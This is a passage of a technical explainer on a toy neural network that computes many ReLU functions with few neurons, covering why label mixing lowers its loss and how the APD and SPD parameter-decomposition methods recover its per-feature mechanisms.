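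If the mixing only helps training find the solution, a network that has already found it should keep its advantage without the mixing. Bhagat and colleagues trained a network on mixed labels, then continued training it from those weights on the clean task. The loss jumped to the naive level or above as soon as the labels changed, and the network did not regain its advantage.

The jump alone would be weak evidence, since almost any network does worse when its labels change. The continued training is stronger evidence because it started from the supposedly unreachable solution and only had to adapt it to slightly different labels. The rank argument leads to the same conclusion for samples with one active feature, since no better solution for clean labels exists there for training to miss. The transplant extends this conclusion to the training distribution, where several features are sometimes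 active together.

### Why mixing lowers the loss

Bhagat and colleagues show by experiment that mixing helps the trained network, but they do not derive the reason. The result is odd because mixing adds a requirement to the task and raises the loss of a network that uses the naive solution and ignores the mixing. The calculation below, which does not come from this literature, extends the rank argument from clean labels to mixed ones.

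A case with two features and one neuron shows the main effect. Let the entry of M that connects features 7 and 42 be 0.3, ten times a typical value, and let only one of the two features be active at a time. When x_7 = 1, the neuron should add 1 to output 7 and 0.3 to output 42. When x_42 = 1, it should add 0.3 to output 7 and 1 to output 42. When either feature is −1, the neuron should add −0.3 to the other feature's output.

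The neuron can read only feature 7 and get both outputs right for that feature. Or it can read both features with a weight of 1 and add the same amount to both outputs. The best amount is then 0.5 on clean labels and 0.65 on mixed ones. The table gives the squared error, averaged over the two features.

| Arrangement | Clean labels, feature at 1 | Mixed labels, feature at 1 | Mixed labels, feature at −1 |
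|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron serves feature 7 only | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.09 |
| Neuron serves both features | 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.09 |

On clean labels, the two arrangements again have the same loss. On mixed labels, the target for the inactive feature's output is nonzero, so part of what a shared neuron adds there is correct, and sharing gives a much lower loss.

If the entry were −0.3, the shared neuron would push the other output in the wrong direction, and the error at a feature value of 1 would be 0.845. Sharing neurons therefore helps when the features' entries in M are positive. About half of the entries are positive, so there are plenty of suitable groups among 100 features.

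In the real network, a single entry of M is only about 0.03, too small to matter much alone. But each feature mixes with 99 others, and the small effects add up along certain combinations of features, the eigenvectors of M. Multiplying an eigenvector by M only rescales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue, written m here. For an embedding of width 1000, standard results on large random matrices put the eigenvalues between about −0.73 and 0.53. The matrix I + M, which gives the neurons' targets for positive inputs, therefore stretches some combinations by about half and shrinks others to about a quarter of their size.

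To find the lowest possible loss, suppose again that each sample has one active feature. Since the network has no biases, multiplying the feature's value by a positive number multiplies every neuron's output by the same number. For example, the response to −0.5 is half the response to −1. The neurons' responses to each feature at 1 and at −1 therefore determine the network's behavior on all such samples.

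These responses fill a matrix R with 100 rows and 200 columns, which again has rank 50 at most. Its target is

T = [I + M, −M]

where the left half belongs to the positive inputs and the right half to the negative ones. As in the naive loss, averaging over a feature's values multiplies each squared error by 1/6, on the left and on the right alike. Averaging over 100 features gives

loss per feature = (1/600) × (sum of the squared entries of T − R)

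By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best matrix of rank 50 leaves an error equal to the sum of the 50 smallest eigenvalues of TT^T. Since M is symmetric, TT^T = (I + M)² + M², and its eigenvalues are (1 + m)² + m². So

loss per feature ≥ (1/600) × (sum of the 50 smallest values of (1 + m)² + m²)

When M is zero, all 100 values are 1, and the bound is 50/600, or 0.0833, which is the naive loss.

Each value is the loss from leaving out one combination of features. With 50 neurons, the network has to leave out 50 combinations, and on clean labels each omission adds the same loss. Mixing makes these losses unequal. Leaving out a combination with eigenvalue m adds a loss of 1 + 2m + 2m², which is below 1 when m is small and negative and above 1 when m is positive. The network can therefore leave out the combinations that add the least loss and keep the rest.

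For the embedding of width 1000, the errors from leaving out each direction add up to about 120, compared with 100 on clean labels, so there is more to compute. But the 50 smallest errors add up to only about 34 instead of 50, which makes the lowest possible loss 0.057. A symmetric random M of the same scale gives 0.055 because its eigenvalues are spread slightly differently.

The middle column of the next table gives this bound for symmetric random matrices of different scales.

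| Scale of M | Lowest possible loss per feature | Lowest possible with non-negative input weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| 0.02 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| 0.028 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.064 |
| 0.04 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| 0.08 | 0.067 | 0.130 |

At small scales, 2m dominates and the bound falls almost linearly, as the measured loss did. At larger scales, 2m² increasingly offsets it, because a strong mixing term adds a lot to what the network must compute. The bound is lowest at a scale of about 0.042.

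The linear gain comes only from the symmetric part of M. When all entries are independent, the symmetric part is smaller than M by a factor of √2, so the initial gain is smaller by the same factor. This would explain why a symmetric random matrix reproduced the embedding's results almost exactly, while an unsymmetric one did so only roughly.

### Non-negative input weights

The bound is too optimistic because it assumes that the network's responses to 1 and −1 can be set independently. Each neuron has only one weight for each feature, and that weight can help with only one sign of the feature. If the weight is positive, the neuron fires when the feature is positive and stays off when it is negative, and a negative weight does the reverse.

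For the embedding of width 1000, the squared targets add up to about 110 for positive inputs and only 10 for negative ones, so fitting the positive inputs matters far more for the loss. A network should therefore use nearly all its input weights for positive inputs, which means making those weights positive.

Suppose that it does so completely. A single negative feature then turns on no neuron, and the whole mixing term for negative inputs remains as an error. On the positive side, the network can still choose the best approximation of rank 50. The bound becomes

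loss per feature ≥ (1/600) × (sum of the 50 smallest values of (1 + m)² + sum of all 100 values of m²)

This is the last column of the table. For a symmetric random M at the embedding's scale of 0.032, it gives about 0.064, and for the embedding itself about 0.065. The lowest value, 0.063, occurs near a scale of 0.028. Bhagat and colleagues found that the loss of their trained networks stopped falling at about 0.03. (They drew the entries independently in that experiment, so the agreement need not be exact.)

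The original network's loss of about 0.06 lies between the general bound of 0.057 and the stricter bound of 0.065, as we would expect if its input weights are mostly but not entirely non-negative. The comparison is rough because the loss is rounded and both bounds assume one active feature per sample.

The calculation also shows that the effect of mixing depends on the embedding width. The scale of M is one over the square root of the width, so a width of 1000 gives 0.032, close to the most useful amount of mixing. A width of 10,000 would give 0.01 and a bound of about 0.071, and a still wider embedding would bring the network back to the naive loss. At a width of 100, the scale is 0.1, and with non-negative input weights the errors on negative inputs alone would contribute about 0.165, twice the naive loss. Braun and colleagues picked a width at which the network beat the naive solution,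 and therefore one at which the mixing helps.

### Comparison with the learned weights

For positive inputs, the best rank-50 approximation is P(I + M), where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the span of the top 50 eigenvectors of M. If the trained network comes close to this solution, its weights should show it in several ways.

The model's neurons should work only with the top 50 eigenvectors. Bhagat and colleagues found that the directions the neurons read from and write to lie mostly in the space spanned by the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, which make up about half of the total. They also multiplied each eigenvector by W_out W_in, leaving out the ReLU, and measured whether it kept its direction. About 50 did, with a sharp fall-off after that. Any product of these two matrices must drop at least 50 directions because only 50 neurons connect them, but the test also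 shows that the dropped directions are the ones with the lowest eigenvalues, which add the least to the loss when dropped.

The solution P(I + M) also determines how strongly the network responds to a feature. On average, the neurons should add 0.63 to the output of a feature with value 1, compared with 0.5 for the corresponding solution on clean labels. Braun and colleagues measured about 0.6 for feature 42, and Bhagat and colleagues measured around 70% across all features.

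The amounts that the neurons add at the other outputs should correlate with the entries of M at about 0.88. Bhagat and colleagues found a strong correlation between the entries of W_out W_in and those of M, with the diagonal entries shifted by a constant that corresponds to the ReLU part of the task. The calculated amounts are typically 0.064, twice the size of the overlaps, which agrees with Braun and colleagues' observation that most of the noise at a width of 1000 came from the neurons.

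When the network is judged on the ReLUs alone, with non-negative input weights and clean labels, P(I + M) has a loss of about 0.091. This is slightly worse than the naive solution, in which 50 neurons handle one feature each, even though the network responds to all 100 features. The result fits the jump in the transplant experiment.

### Weights built from the mixing matrix

Bhagat and colleagues observed that W_in is mostly non-negative, and that both weight matrices are sparse, with a few large entries and many small ones. The first observation led them to construct the weights without training, using semi-non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates a matrix by a product of two smaller ones, one of which must have no negative entries. They applied it to the mixing matrix and used the non-negative factor as W_in and the other as W_out.

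The resulting network's loss was below the naive loss over a range of scales, and it fell and rose with the scale much as the trained network's did. The construction involved no training on ReLUs, so this is good evidence that M determines most of the solution. But the loss stayed higher than the trained network's, and the weights were less sparse.

The difference probably comes from samples in which several features are active. When all active features are positive, the output of a network with non-negative input weights depends only on the product W_out W_in. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, and factorising it does not favour any one pair. The pairs give different outputs when positive and negative features feed into the same neuron, because the negative features reduce its input or turn it off. This happens less often in a neuron with large weights on only a few features.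 Training includes samples with both positive and negative features, so it could favour sparse weights. The small negative weights may also help by correcting some of the mixing for negative inputs. Nobody has tested either explanation.

Bhagat and colleagues say they did not fully reverse-engineer the network. The rank bound explains the size of the network's advantage and the eigenvectors it uses, but it leaves open which features share which neurons and how much of the loss at p = 0.01 comes from collisions, both of which an exact account of the weights would have to explain.

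## What attribution-based parameter decomposition recovered

Braun and colleagues tested attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) on the network before anyone had traced the network's low loss to the mixing matrix. The later finding doesn't undermine the test, because APD never uses the training labels. It compares its parts with the trained network (the target network), whatever that network computes.

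The researchers hoped to find one part for each of the 100 features. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the paper, said in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP that each part's input weights should carry one feature to several neurons, and its output weights should carry those neurons' results to the same feature's output (Filan, 2025).

Each parameter component has its own version of W_in and W_out, with 100,000 weights in total. The embedding is not split into components. Braun and colleagues started with 130 components because components often "die" in training, meaning no input activates them any more. The 30 spares make it more likely that every feature ends up with a component. Together, the 130 components have about 13 million weights, while the network itself has only 100,000 trained weights. This size is one reason Braun and colleagues consider APD suitable only for toy networks.

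### One training step

The components start from random values, and every training step runs the data through the network twice.

The first run uses the target network. APD calculates the gradients of its outputs, which give the change in each output per small change in each weight. To estimate how much an output would change without a given component, APD multiplies each weight's gradient by the component's value for that weight and adds up the products. The component's attribution is the typical size of this estimate across the 100 outputs:

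A_c(x) = √[ (1/100) Σ_o ( Σ_w (∂f_o/∂w) P_c,w )² ]

Here P_c,w is the value of weight w in component c, and f_o is output o of the target network.

An exact answer would require one run for every combination of removed components, or about 10³⁹ runs per input. The gradient estimate takes far less compute but is rough. Suppose a component contains a weight of 0.8 from feature 42 to a neuron and a weight of 0.5 from that neuron to output 42. When x_42 = 1, removing the component lowers output 42 by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The gradient estimate is 0.8 because it adds together the effects of removing each weight separately. The doubling matters little because APD only uses the estimates to rank components, and the estimates for all components of this kind are doubled.

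Inactive neurons are a more serious problem. If a neuron reads features 7 and 42 with weights of 1, and their values are 0.8 and −0.9, the neuron receives −0.1 and outputs zero. Every gradient through it is also zero, so it adds nothing to either feature's attribution, even though removing feature 42's component would turn the neuron on.

APD then selects the components for the second run. Braun and colleagues used "batch top-k", which pools the attributions from a whole batch and keeps the largest, rather than simply keeping the k largest for each input. With 2,048 samples, 130 components and k = 1.28, it keeps 2,621 of 266,240 attributions. One sample can have three active components and another none, as long as the average is 1.28.

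The second run is the sparse forward pass. It replaces the weights of the target network with the sum of the selected components,

κ(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) P_c

where s_c(x) is 1 if component c is selected for input x and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the selected components so that this run's output comes closer to the target network's.

Sharkey told Filan how this makes components specialise. If two components respond to feature 42, one usually has a slightly larger attribution. The cut-off keeps that one more often, so it gets more of the updates, which increase its attribution further.

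### The losses

The faithfulness loss compares the sum of all the components with the target network's weights θ*:

L_faithfulness = Σ_w ( θ*_w − Σ_c P_c,w )²

The minimality loss is the mean squared difference between the outputs of the two runs:

L_minimality(x) = (1/100) Σ_o ( f_o(x; θ*) − f_o(x; κ(x)) )²

This loss measures how well a chosen average number of components reproduces the output. Despite its name, it does not count components, because the experimenter sets their average number by choosing k.

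The simplicity loss should penalise rank, but rank takes only whole values, so gradient descent cannot reduce it gradually. Braun and colleagues therefore penalise the singular values λ, which measure the sizes of the perpendicular rank-one pieces in a singular value decomposition:

L_simplicity(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l Σ_m |λ_c,l,m|^0.9

The index l runs over the component's two matrices, and m over the singular values of each. A rank-one matrix with a singular value of 1 has a penalty of 1. A rank-two matrix with two singular values of 0.71 has the same sum of squared weights but a penalty of 1.46, so the penalty favours low rank. Unlike rank, it also falls when all the weights shrink. Reducing the rank-one matrix's weights by a tenth lowers its penalty to 0.91.

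For this network, Braun and colleagues added a fourth loss that compares the outputs of the 50 neurons in the two runs. Matching only the final output might be too weak a test, since different computations can produce the same output and the attributions are imperfect. But matching the neurons too closely could also be wrong. Theories of computation in superposition predict that unused mechanisms add small amounts of noise to the neurons' inputs, which the ReLU then filters out. A sparse forward pass leaves those mechanisms out, so it should not have to reproduce their noise. Braun and colleagues compare the neurons after the ReLU and call the right balance an open problem.

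In the one-layer experiment, the simplicity loss had a weight of 10 and the other three losses a weight of 1.

### Why one component per feature should win

Braun and colleagues derive minimality and simplicity from a single quantity, the number of bits needed to describe which components the network uses on an input. Naming one of C components takes log₂ C bits. Each unit of the component's rank takes another α bits, where α is a precision that the experimenter chooses. The description length for an input is therefore

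Σ over active components of (log₂ C + α × total rank)

where the total rank adds up the ranks of a component's matrices.

With 130 components, naming one takes about 7 bits. If the input weights and output weights of feature 42 each have rank one, describing them as two components would take 14 + 2α bits, because both would always be active together. Describing them as one takes 7 + 2α bits, so they belong in a single component.

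Features 7 and 42, by contrast, are rarely active together. If each has its own component, the description takes 7 + 2α bits when only one of them is active. A joint component would take 7 + 4α bits in the same case, and would save the 7 bits needed to name a second component only when both are active. At a feature probability of 0.01, both are active in about one in 200 of the samples that contain either feature. The joint component therefore gives a shorter description on average only if α is below about 0.02 bits, which is almost no precision.

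If the weights can be split by feature, one component per feature is clearly the best solution by this measure. When APD puts two features into one component, the cause is either the losses used in practice or the training.

### The recovered components

APD found a component for each of the 100 features. To compare them with the target network, Braun and colleagues calculated neuron contributions (each neuron's input weight times its output weight for a feature) from the weights of individual components. For every feature, the predominant component used the same neurons as the target network.

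The match was imperfect. Some mismatch is appropriate, because the target network's contributions can include interference from other features' mechanisms, which a component for one feature should leave out. But the components' contributions were also systematically too small, an error that Braun and colleagues call shrinkage.

The same error had appeared in the simpler test, where networks only store features. With 5 features in 2 dimensions, the components' weights pointed in almost exactly the right directions but had only 89% of the right length. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, they had 94% of the right length. Shrinkage affects neuron contributions more, because each contribution is the product of two weights. If a component's input and output weights are each 90% of their correct size, its contribution is 81% of the correct size.

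The faithfulness loss keeps the sum of the components close to the target weights, so most of what is missing from a feature's main component must be in other components. For the storage networks, Braun and colleagues suspect a trade-off between the minimality loss and the simplicity loss, which falls when weights shrink. They attribute much of the shrinkage in the compressed computation network to batch top-k, which often activates more components than there are active features and so spreads a feature's computation over several components.

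The output weights may be a further cause, which they do not discuss. Suppose one neuron reads features 7 and 42 with weights of 1 and adds half of its result to each of the two outputs. Its input weights split exactly into [1, 0] and [0, 1], one piece per feature. But the target network adds 0.5 to both outputs when only x_7 = 1, and also when only x_42 = 1. Each component would need the neuron's full output weights to reproduce this alone, and the two components' output weights would then add up to twice the target's.

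| Output weights in each component | Do they sum to the target's? | Result for x_7 = 1, using feature 7's component only | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | No, to twice as much | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) | Yes | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 |
| (0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25) | Yes | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.125 |

The faithful split with shrunken weights has the smaller error of the two, so the losses favour it. The same limit applies to 100 features and 50 neurons. If 100 rank-one pieces add up to the output weights, and each returns a scaled copy of the layer's output for its own feature, the scales average one half. APD can avoid this limit by activating a second component to supply the missing output weights or by giving components a higher rank. Bushnaq and colleagues later concluded that the output weights should not be split by feature.

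### Removing half of the components

A decomposition can have low losses without reflecting how the target network works. For example, one could train 100 small networks from scratch, each to reproduce the target's output for one feature, and then add a component equal to the target's weights minus the sum of the other 100. This set would be perfectly faithful, and a single component would be enough for any one feature, but the first 100 components would be unrelated to the target's own computation.

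Braun and colleagues exclude such cases with a stricter definition of inactive components. Removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, must leave the output unchanged. In the example, removing only the last component would change the output a lot, so it is not inactive. APD checks this condition approximately with its attributions. It computes them from gradients, one component at a time, so it can't guarantee that components can be removed in combination.

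Braun and colleagues also tested this more directly by running the decomposed network with half of its components removed at random. The "scrubbed" runs spared the components for the active features, while the "anti-scrubbed" runs removed them along with others. The paper gives the number removed as 50, which is half of 100 rather than 130, so the count presumably excludes the dead components.

Across 10,000 samples with x_42 = 1 as the only active feature, removing unrelated components changed the outputs only slightly and left their overall shape intact. On inputs from the training distribution, the mean squared error against the target network was not much higher in scrubbed runs than in runs with all the selected components in place, but it rose sharply in anti-scrubbed runs.

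The scrubbed runs are better evidence than the matching neuron contributions because they would reveal a computation that depended on many components at once. The comparison of contributions uses only the best component for each feature and leaves out the others. APD was also not trained on random removals, so its losses do not guarantee this result. The scrubbed runs do not test partial removal, which the stricter definition also requires.

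The errors in both the scrubbed and anti-scrubbed runs had two peaks. Braun and colleagues attribute this to components that partly represent a second feature. For example, the component for feature 7 might also contain some of the weights for feature 42. When only feature 42 is active, a scrubbed run keeps feature 42's own component but may remove feature 7's, which increases the error. An anti-scrubbed run always removes feature 42's own component, but the error is smaller if feature 7's component remains.

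The minimality loss does little to prevent this, because it trains the selected components to do more and does not train the others. Filan suggested to Sharkey that APD could also train the components rejected for an input to matter less on that input. Sharkey thought the idea might be useful and did not recall trying it.

### How many components to activate

Braun and colleagues set k = 1.28, although a sample contains only 100 × 0.01 = 1 active feature on average. The number of active features varies from batch to batch, and with k = 1 about half of the batches would have more active features than components APD could activate. They chose the higher value so that this would almost never happen. APD could then handle the rarer samples with many active features, and it had little reason to put two features into one component.

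The disadvantage is that most batches now allow more active components than they need, and APD activates the extra ones. To measure the effect, Braun and colleagues took samples with one active feature and allowed only one component per sample. The error was large for a considerable minority of features, although it was low for all of them with the usual k = 1.28. APD also tended to activate more components for the features with the largest errors.

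The errors can be large because the computation multiplies input weights by output weights. If two components each contain a feature's input and output weights at half their full size, together they compute its full ReLU, but either one alone computes only a quarter of it.

Retraining with k = 1 reduced the number of split features but increased the number of components that fully represented two features. Braun and colleagues' explanation is that when there are more active features than active components, a component that handles two features lowers the minimality loss, even though its higher rank raises the simplicity loss.

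The margin in k = 1.28 may have been larger than necessary. Braun and colleagues mention a batch size of 256 when they explain the choice, but their list of training settings gives 2,048, and the number of active features in a batch varies relatively less when the batch is larger.

| Batch size | Average number of active features | Standard deviation | Places at k = 1.28 | Margin in standard deviations |
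|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 16 | 328 | 4.5 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 45 | 2,621 | 12.7 |

If the runs did use batches of 2,048, a k of 1.1 would have given the same protection as a k of 1.28 gives with batches of 256, while leaving about a third as many surplus places.

Counting active features may also overstate how many components the network needs. Half of the active features are negative, and a negative feature on its own turns on few neurons because, as Bhagat and colleagues found, the input weights are mostly non-negative. A batch of 2,048 samples has only about 1,024 positive features, so even k = 1 leaves about twice as many places as there are features that strongly activate the neurons. This surplus could be why some features remained split, and it makes a shortage of places a less convincing explanation for the components with two features.

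Nobody would know the right k for a realistic network in advance. Sharkey told Filan that in the toy networks, the researchers could search for values of k that recovered the mechanisms they already knew were there. APD can reach the expected decomposition of this network, but the researchers used that decomposition to tune APD, so this success is little evidence that the method would find an unknown one.

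Braun and colleagues also tried a version without k that penalises the attributions directly. It worked less well in early experiments, and they did not identify why.

### The two-layer network

The two-layer network has 25 neurons per layer, and each component has four matrices. Braun and colleagues started with 200 components, which allowed for 100 to become inactive. They trained for 10,000 steps instead of 40,000, with a weight of 2 on the minimality loss and 7 on the simplicity loss.

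The two-layer results resembled those for one layer. APD found components that used neurons in both layers, and their contributions closely matched those in the target network. In the ablation test, removing unrelated components again did little damage.

The evidence from neuron contributions is somewhat weaker than before. Braun and colleagues joined the matrices of the two layers and calculated contributions as if all 50 neurons read directly from the features. But the second layer also receives the first layer's output, so this measure omits anything that passes through both layers.

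The decomposition had more errors than in the one-layer network. More components represented two features, and at k = 1.28 some features were again split across several components. As before, lowering k to 1 reduced the number of split features but increased the number of components that represented two features.

The extra layer may be partly responsible. The simplicity loss sums penalties over all matrices, so a mechanism spread over two layers can receive a larger penalty than an equivalent one in a single layer. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that APD may therefore work less well on mechanisms that span many layers. But the two experiments also used different settings, and APD's results depend strongly on the loss weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra layer.

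Braun and colleagues removed most of the errors by forcing every matrix in every component of the two-layer network to have rank one. A rank-one input matrix responds to only one direction of the residual stream and always activates the neurons in the same proportions. Two features that use different combinations of neurons need two such matrices, so one component can no longer fully represent both. The constraint also almost eliminated the splitting of features, even at k = 1.28.

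Rank-one components work here because the mechanisms are simple enough to fit into rank-one matrices. In a network with more complex mechanisms, each component could hold only part of a mechanism, and a later step would have to join the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD worked poorly on networks of more than two layers because its results depended too much on the choice of settings.

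## What stochastic parameter decomposition recovered

Bushnaq and colleagues designed stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) to avoid APD's preset number of active components and its rough gradient estimates. SPD learns to predict how much of each part it can remove on a given input without changing the network's output. During training, it removes random amounts within the predicted limits and compares the resulting output with the target network's.

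On the one-layer network, SPD split the input weights W_in by feature, as APD had. It did not split the output weights W_out by feature, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD's split of W_out was incorrect.

### Rank-one subcomponents

SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices, which Bushnaq and colleagues call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_c^T

For W_in, V_c is a vector of 1000 numbers that gives a direction in the residual stream. Its dot product with the residual stream is the subcomponent's inner activation. U_c is a vector of 50 numbers that sets how much of the inner activation goes to each neuron. The experimenter chooses the number of subcomponents, which may be larger than the matrix's rank.

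An SPD subcomponent of either matrix takes 1,050 numbers to store, whereas an APD component takes 100,000. With 100 subcomponents for each of the two matrices, SPD stores 210,000 numbers, compared with APD's 13 million. Every subcomponent has rank one by construction, so SPD also doesn't need a loss term that rewards simplicity.

The disadvantage is that each subcomponent is limited to one matrix and to rank one. A mechanism that spans several matrices or has a higher rank is split across several subcomponents, and someone has to work out which ones belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues did this by inspection in the toy networks and left an automatic method for later work.

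### Causal importance and the four losses

The causal importance of a subcomponent on a given input is a number g between 0 and 1, the fraction of the subcomponent that must be kept to leave the output unchanged. If g is 0.95, up to 5% of the subcomponent can be removed, and if g is 0, any fraction of it can be.

In each training step, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random number called a mask,

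m_c(x) = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c

where r_c is uniform between 0 and 1. The mask is therefore uniform between g_c and 1. Each subcomponent gets its own r_c, so every combination of full and partial removals has some chance of coming up. SPD thus trains directly for removal in any combination, which APD could only estimate from gradients.

Measuring the true importance of every subcomponent on every input would take far too many runs, so SPD predicts it. Each subcomponent has its own small network with one hidden layer. The network takes the inner activation as input, and its output is clipped to the range from 0 to 1 to give g. Because clipping leaves no gradient outside that range, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the function a slight slope below 0 when computing masks and above 1 when computing the penalty on importance.

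Because each of these small networks takes only one number as input, they can miss interactions. If an active feature 7 would turn on a neuron but a negative feature 42 keeps it off, removing feature 42's subcomponent changes the output, whereas removing it when feature 7 is inactive changes nothing. The subcomponent's inner activation is the same in both cases, so its predicted importance must be the same too. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger models will need importance functions that take more information, such as the inner activations of all the subcomponents.

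SPD minimises a sum of four losses. The faithfulness loss is the same as APD's, except that it is an average over all N = 100,000 weights:

L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σ_l Σ_i,j ( W^l_ij − Σ_c U^l_ic V^l_cj )²

The index l runs over the matrices, here W_in and W_out. The stochastic reconstruction loss compares the output of the masked network, with weights W′, with the target's output:

L_recon = D( f(x; W′), f(x; W) )

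D is the mean squared error for this network. Masking everything at once makes this loss noisy, so the third loss masks one matrix at a time, leaves the others as they are in the target network, and averages the results over the L matrices:

L_layerwise = (1/L) Σ_l D( f(x; W with only matrix l masked), f(x; W) )

With these three losses alone, SPD could simply give every subcomponent an importance of 1. All masks would then equal 1, and the masked network would match the target whatever the subcomponents were. The fourth loss penalises importance:

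L_importance = Σ_l Σ_c |g^l_c(x)|^p

The total is

L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_recon + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_importance

Bushnaq and colleagues used p = 2 here, so the penalty squares each subcomponent's importance. A squared penalty is usually a mistake in methods that penalise activations, because splitting an activation of 1 into two halves lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.5. Splitting a necessary subcomponent into two halves, however, doubles the penalty, because the network needs both halves and each has an importance near 1.

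### One masking step

Suppose x_42 = 0.75 and all other features are zero. One neuron has an effective weight of 0.8 from feature 42, so it receives 0.6 in the target network. Partway through training, the subcomponent that mainly reads feature 42 contributes 0.5, and a subcomponent that mainly reads feature 7 contributes the other 0.1.

| Subcomponent of W_in | Supplies before masking | Importance g | Random r | Mask m | Supplies after masking |
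|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly feature 42 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mainly feature 7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Mainly feature 13 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total | 0.6 | | | | 0.53 |

The neuron now receives 0.53 instead of 0.6, and the reconstruction losses rise. Training could fix this by raising the importance of feature 7's subcomponent, but that would increase the penalty whenever feature 42 was active. Moving the misplaced 0.1 into feature 42's subcomponent adds no penalty, and the mask on feature 7's subcomponent then has no effect on this input.

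In the same situation, APD would have left out feature 7's component and not trained it on that input. The random masks also train the unneeded parts to matter less, which is the effect Filan had wanted for APD.

An exact solution exists for W_in. A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' forum post about SPD pointed out that the 100 embedding directions are linearly independent. Each feature can therefore have a V_c whose dot product is 1 with its own direction and 0 with the other 99. If U_c is the feature's column in the effective input weights, the 100 subcomponents together treat every input exactly as W_in does. The subcomponents of inactive features contribute nothing, so masking them has no effect.

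### Settings and results for the one-layer network

Bushnaq and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a constant learning rate, batches of 2,048 samples and the same feature probability as the target network, 0.01. Both reconstruction losses had a coefficient of 1, and one random set of masks per step was enough. The remaining settings differed between the one-layer network and its deeper variants.

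| | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial subcomponents per matrix | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Importance coefficient β₃ | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| Learning rate | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Training steps | 30,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Hidden neurons in each importance function | 16 | 16 | 128 |

In the one-layer network, SPD split W_in into 100 subcomponents, one for each feature, although the matrix has a rank of at most 50. The count is weak evidence because the run started with 100 subcomponents per matrix and could not have found more. The one-to-one match with features is stronger evidence. The count is more informative for W_out, where only 50 of the initial 100 subcomponents remained in use.

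Bushnaq and colleagues again compared the subcomponents with the target network using neuron contributions. For each of the 100 features, a subcomponent of W_in had nearly the same contributions as the target. They report a much closer match than APD's, with less shrinkage.

Part of this improvement comes from a change in the measurement. Braun and colleagues multiplied each APD component's own input weights by its own output weights, so shrinkage in either one lowered the result. For SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues multiplied each subcomponent of W_in by the sum of all W_out subcomponents, which the faithfulness loss keeps close to the target model's W_out. Their comparison therefore tests only how well SPD split W_in.

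The simpler storage networks give a fairer comparison, since both methods had to recover the same columns. With 5 features in 2 dimensions, the columns SPD recovered averaged 99% of the correct length, and those APD recovered averaged 89%. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the averages were 101% for SPD and 94% for APD. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the difference to APD's simplicity loss. SPD penalises a subcomponent's importance but not the size of its weights.

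### Single inputs and the importance coefficient

Bushnaq and colleagues also set each feature to 0.75 in turn, with all others at zero, and recorded the predicted importance of every subcomponent in a table with a row for each feature and a column for each subcomponent. They reordered the columns to put the most important subcomponent for each feature on the diagonal where possible. This reordering would give almost any table a strong diagonal, so the useful evidence is how close to zero the off-diagonal entries are. At the chosen coefficient, each feature activated only its own subcomponent of W_in but many subcomponents of W_out.

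They repeated the test with other values of β₃. When β₃ was too low, several subcomponents of W_in had high importance for the same feature, because the penalty for keeping unnecessary ones was too small. When it was too high, importances fell well below 1 and the masked network no longer reproduced the target's output closely.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows where the second problem begins. When a single feature has the value x, the squares of everything the neurons add to the 100 outputs sum to about 0.8x², according to the earlier estimate of the network's weights. Averaged over the outputs, this is 0.008x². A mask m on the feature's subcomponent reduces all these additions by the fraction 1 − m, and the average of (1 − m)² for a mask between g and 1 is (1 − g)²/3. The layerwise loss adds half as much again, because it averages over two matrices and only one of them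 contains this subcomponent. The terms that depend on g are then about

0.004x² (1 − g)² + β₃ g²

and their sum is smallest at

g = 0.004x² / (0.004x² + β₃)

For W_out, suppose that the output depends equally on all 50 subcomponents. They share the same reconstruction error but each pays its own penalty, so 50β₃ replaces β₃. With x = 0.75, the best importances are:

| β₃ | Feature's subcomponent of W_in | Each of 50 subcomponents of W_out |
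|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.00001 (used) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.0001 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

W_out is therefore much more sensitive to the coefficient than W_in. The importance also depends on the feature's value. At x = 0.05 and the coefficient used, the best importance in W_in is only about 0.5, because such a weak feature hardly affects the loss.

Too high a coefficient also made SPD split W_out into roughly one subcomponent per feature, many of them with small importances for other features. This resembles APD's result. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the middle setting as just right partly because it gives the correct number of subcomponents, 50. If this were their only reason, the result for W_out would be circular.

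Bushnaq and colleagues recommend checking that the masked network performs almost as well as the original, and that at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs. The high setting fails both checks, so one can reject it even without knowing the mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that β₃ needs far less precise tuning than APD's k.

### The two-layer and three-layer networks

In the two-layer network, SPD found 100 groups of input subcomponents, each computing the function of one feature with neurons in both layers. It also found 50 subcomponents across the two output matrices. All 50 were important for every feature, so Bushnaq and colleagues regard them as one rank-50 part that spans both layers. In the three-layer network, which has 102 features, SPD found 102 groups and one part of rank 51.

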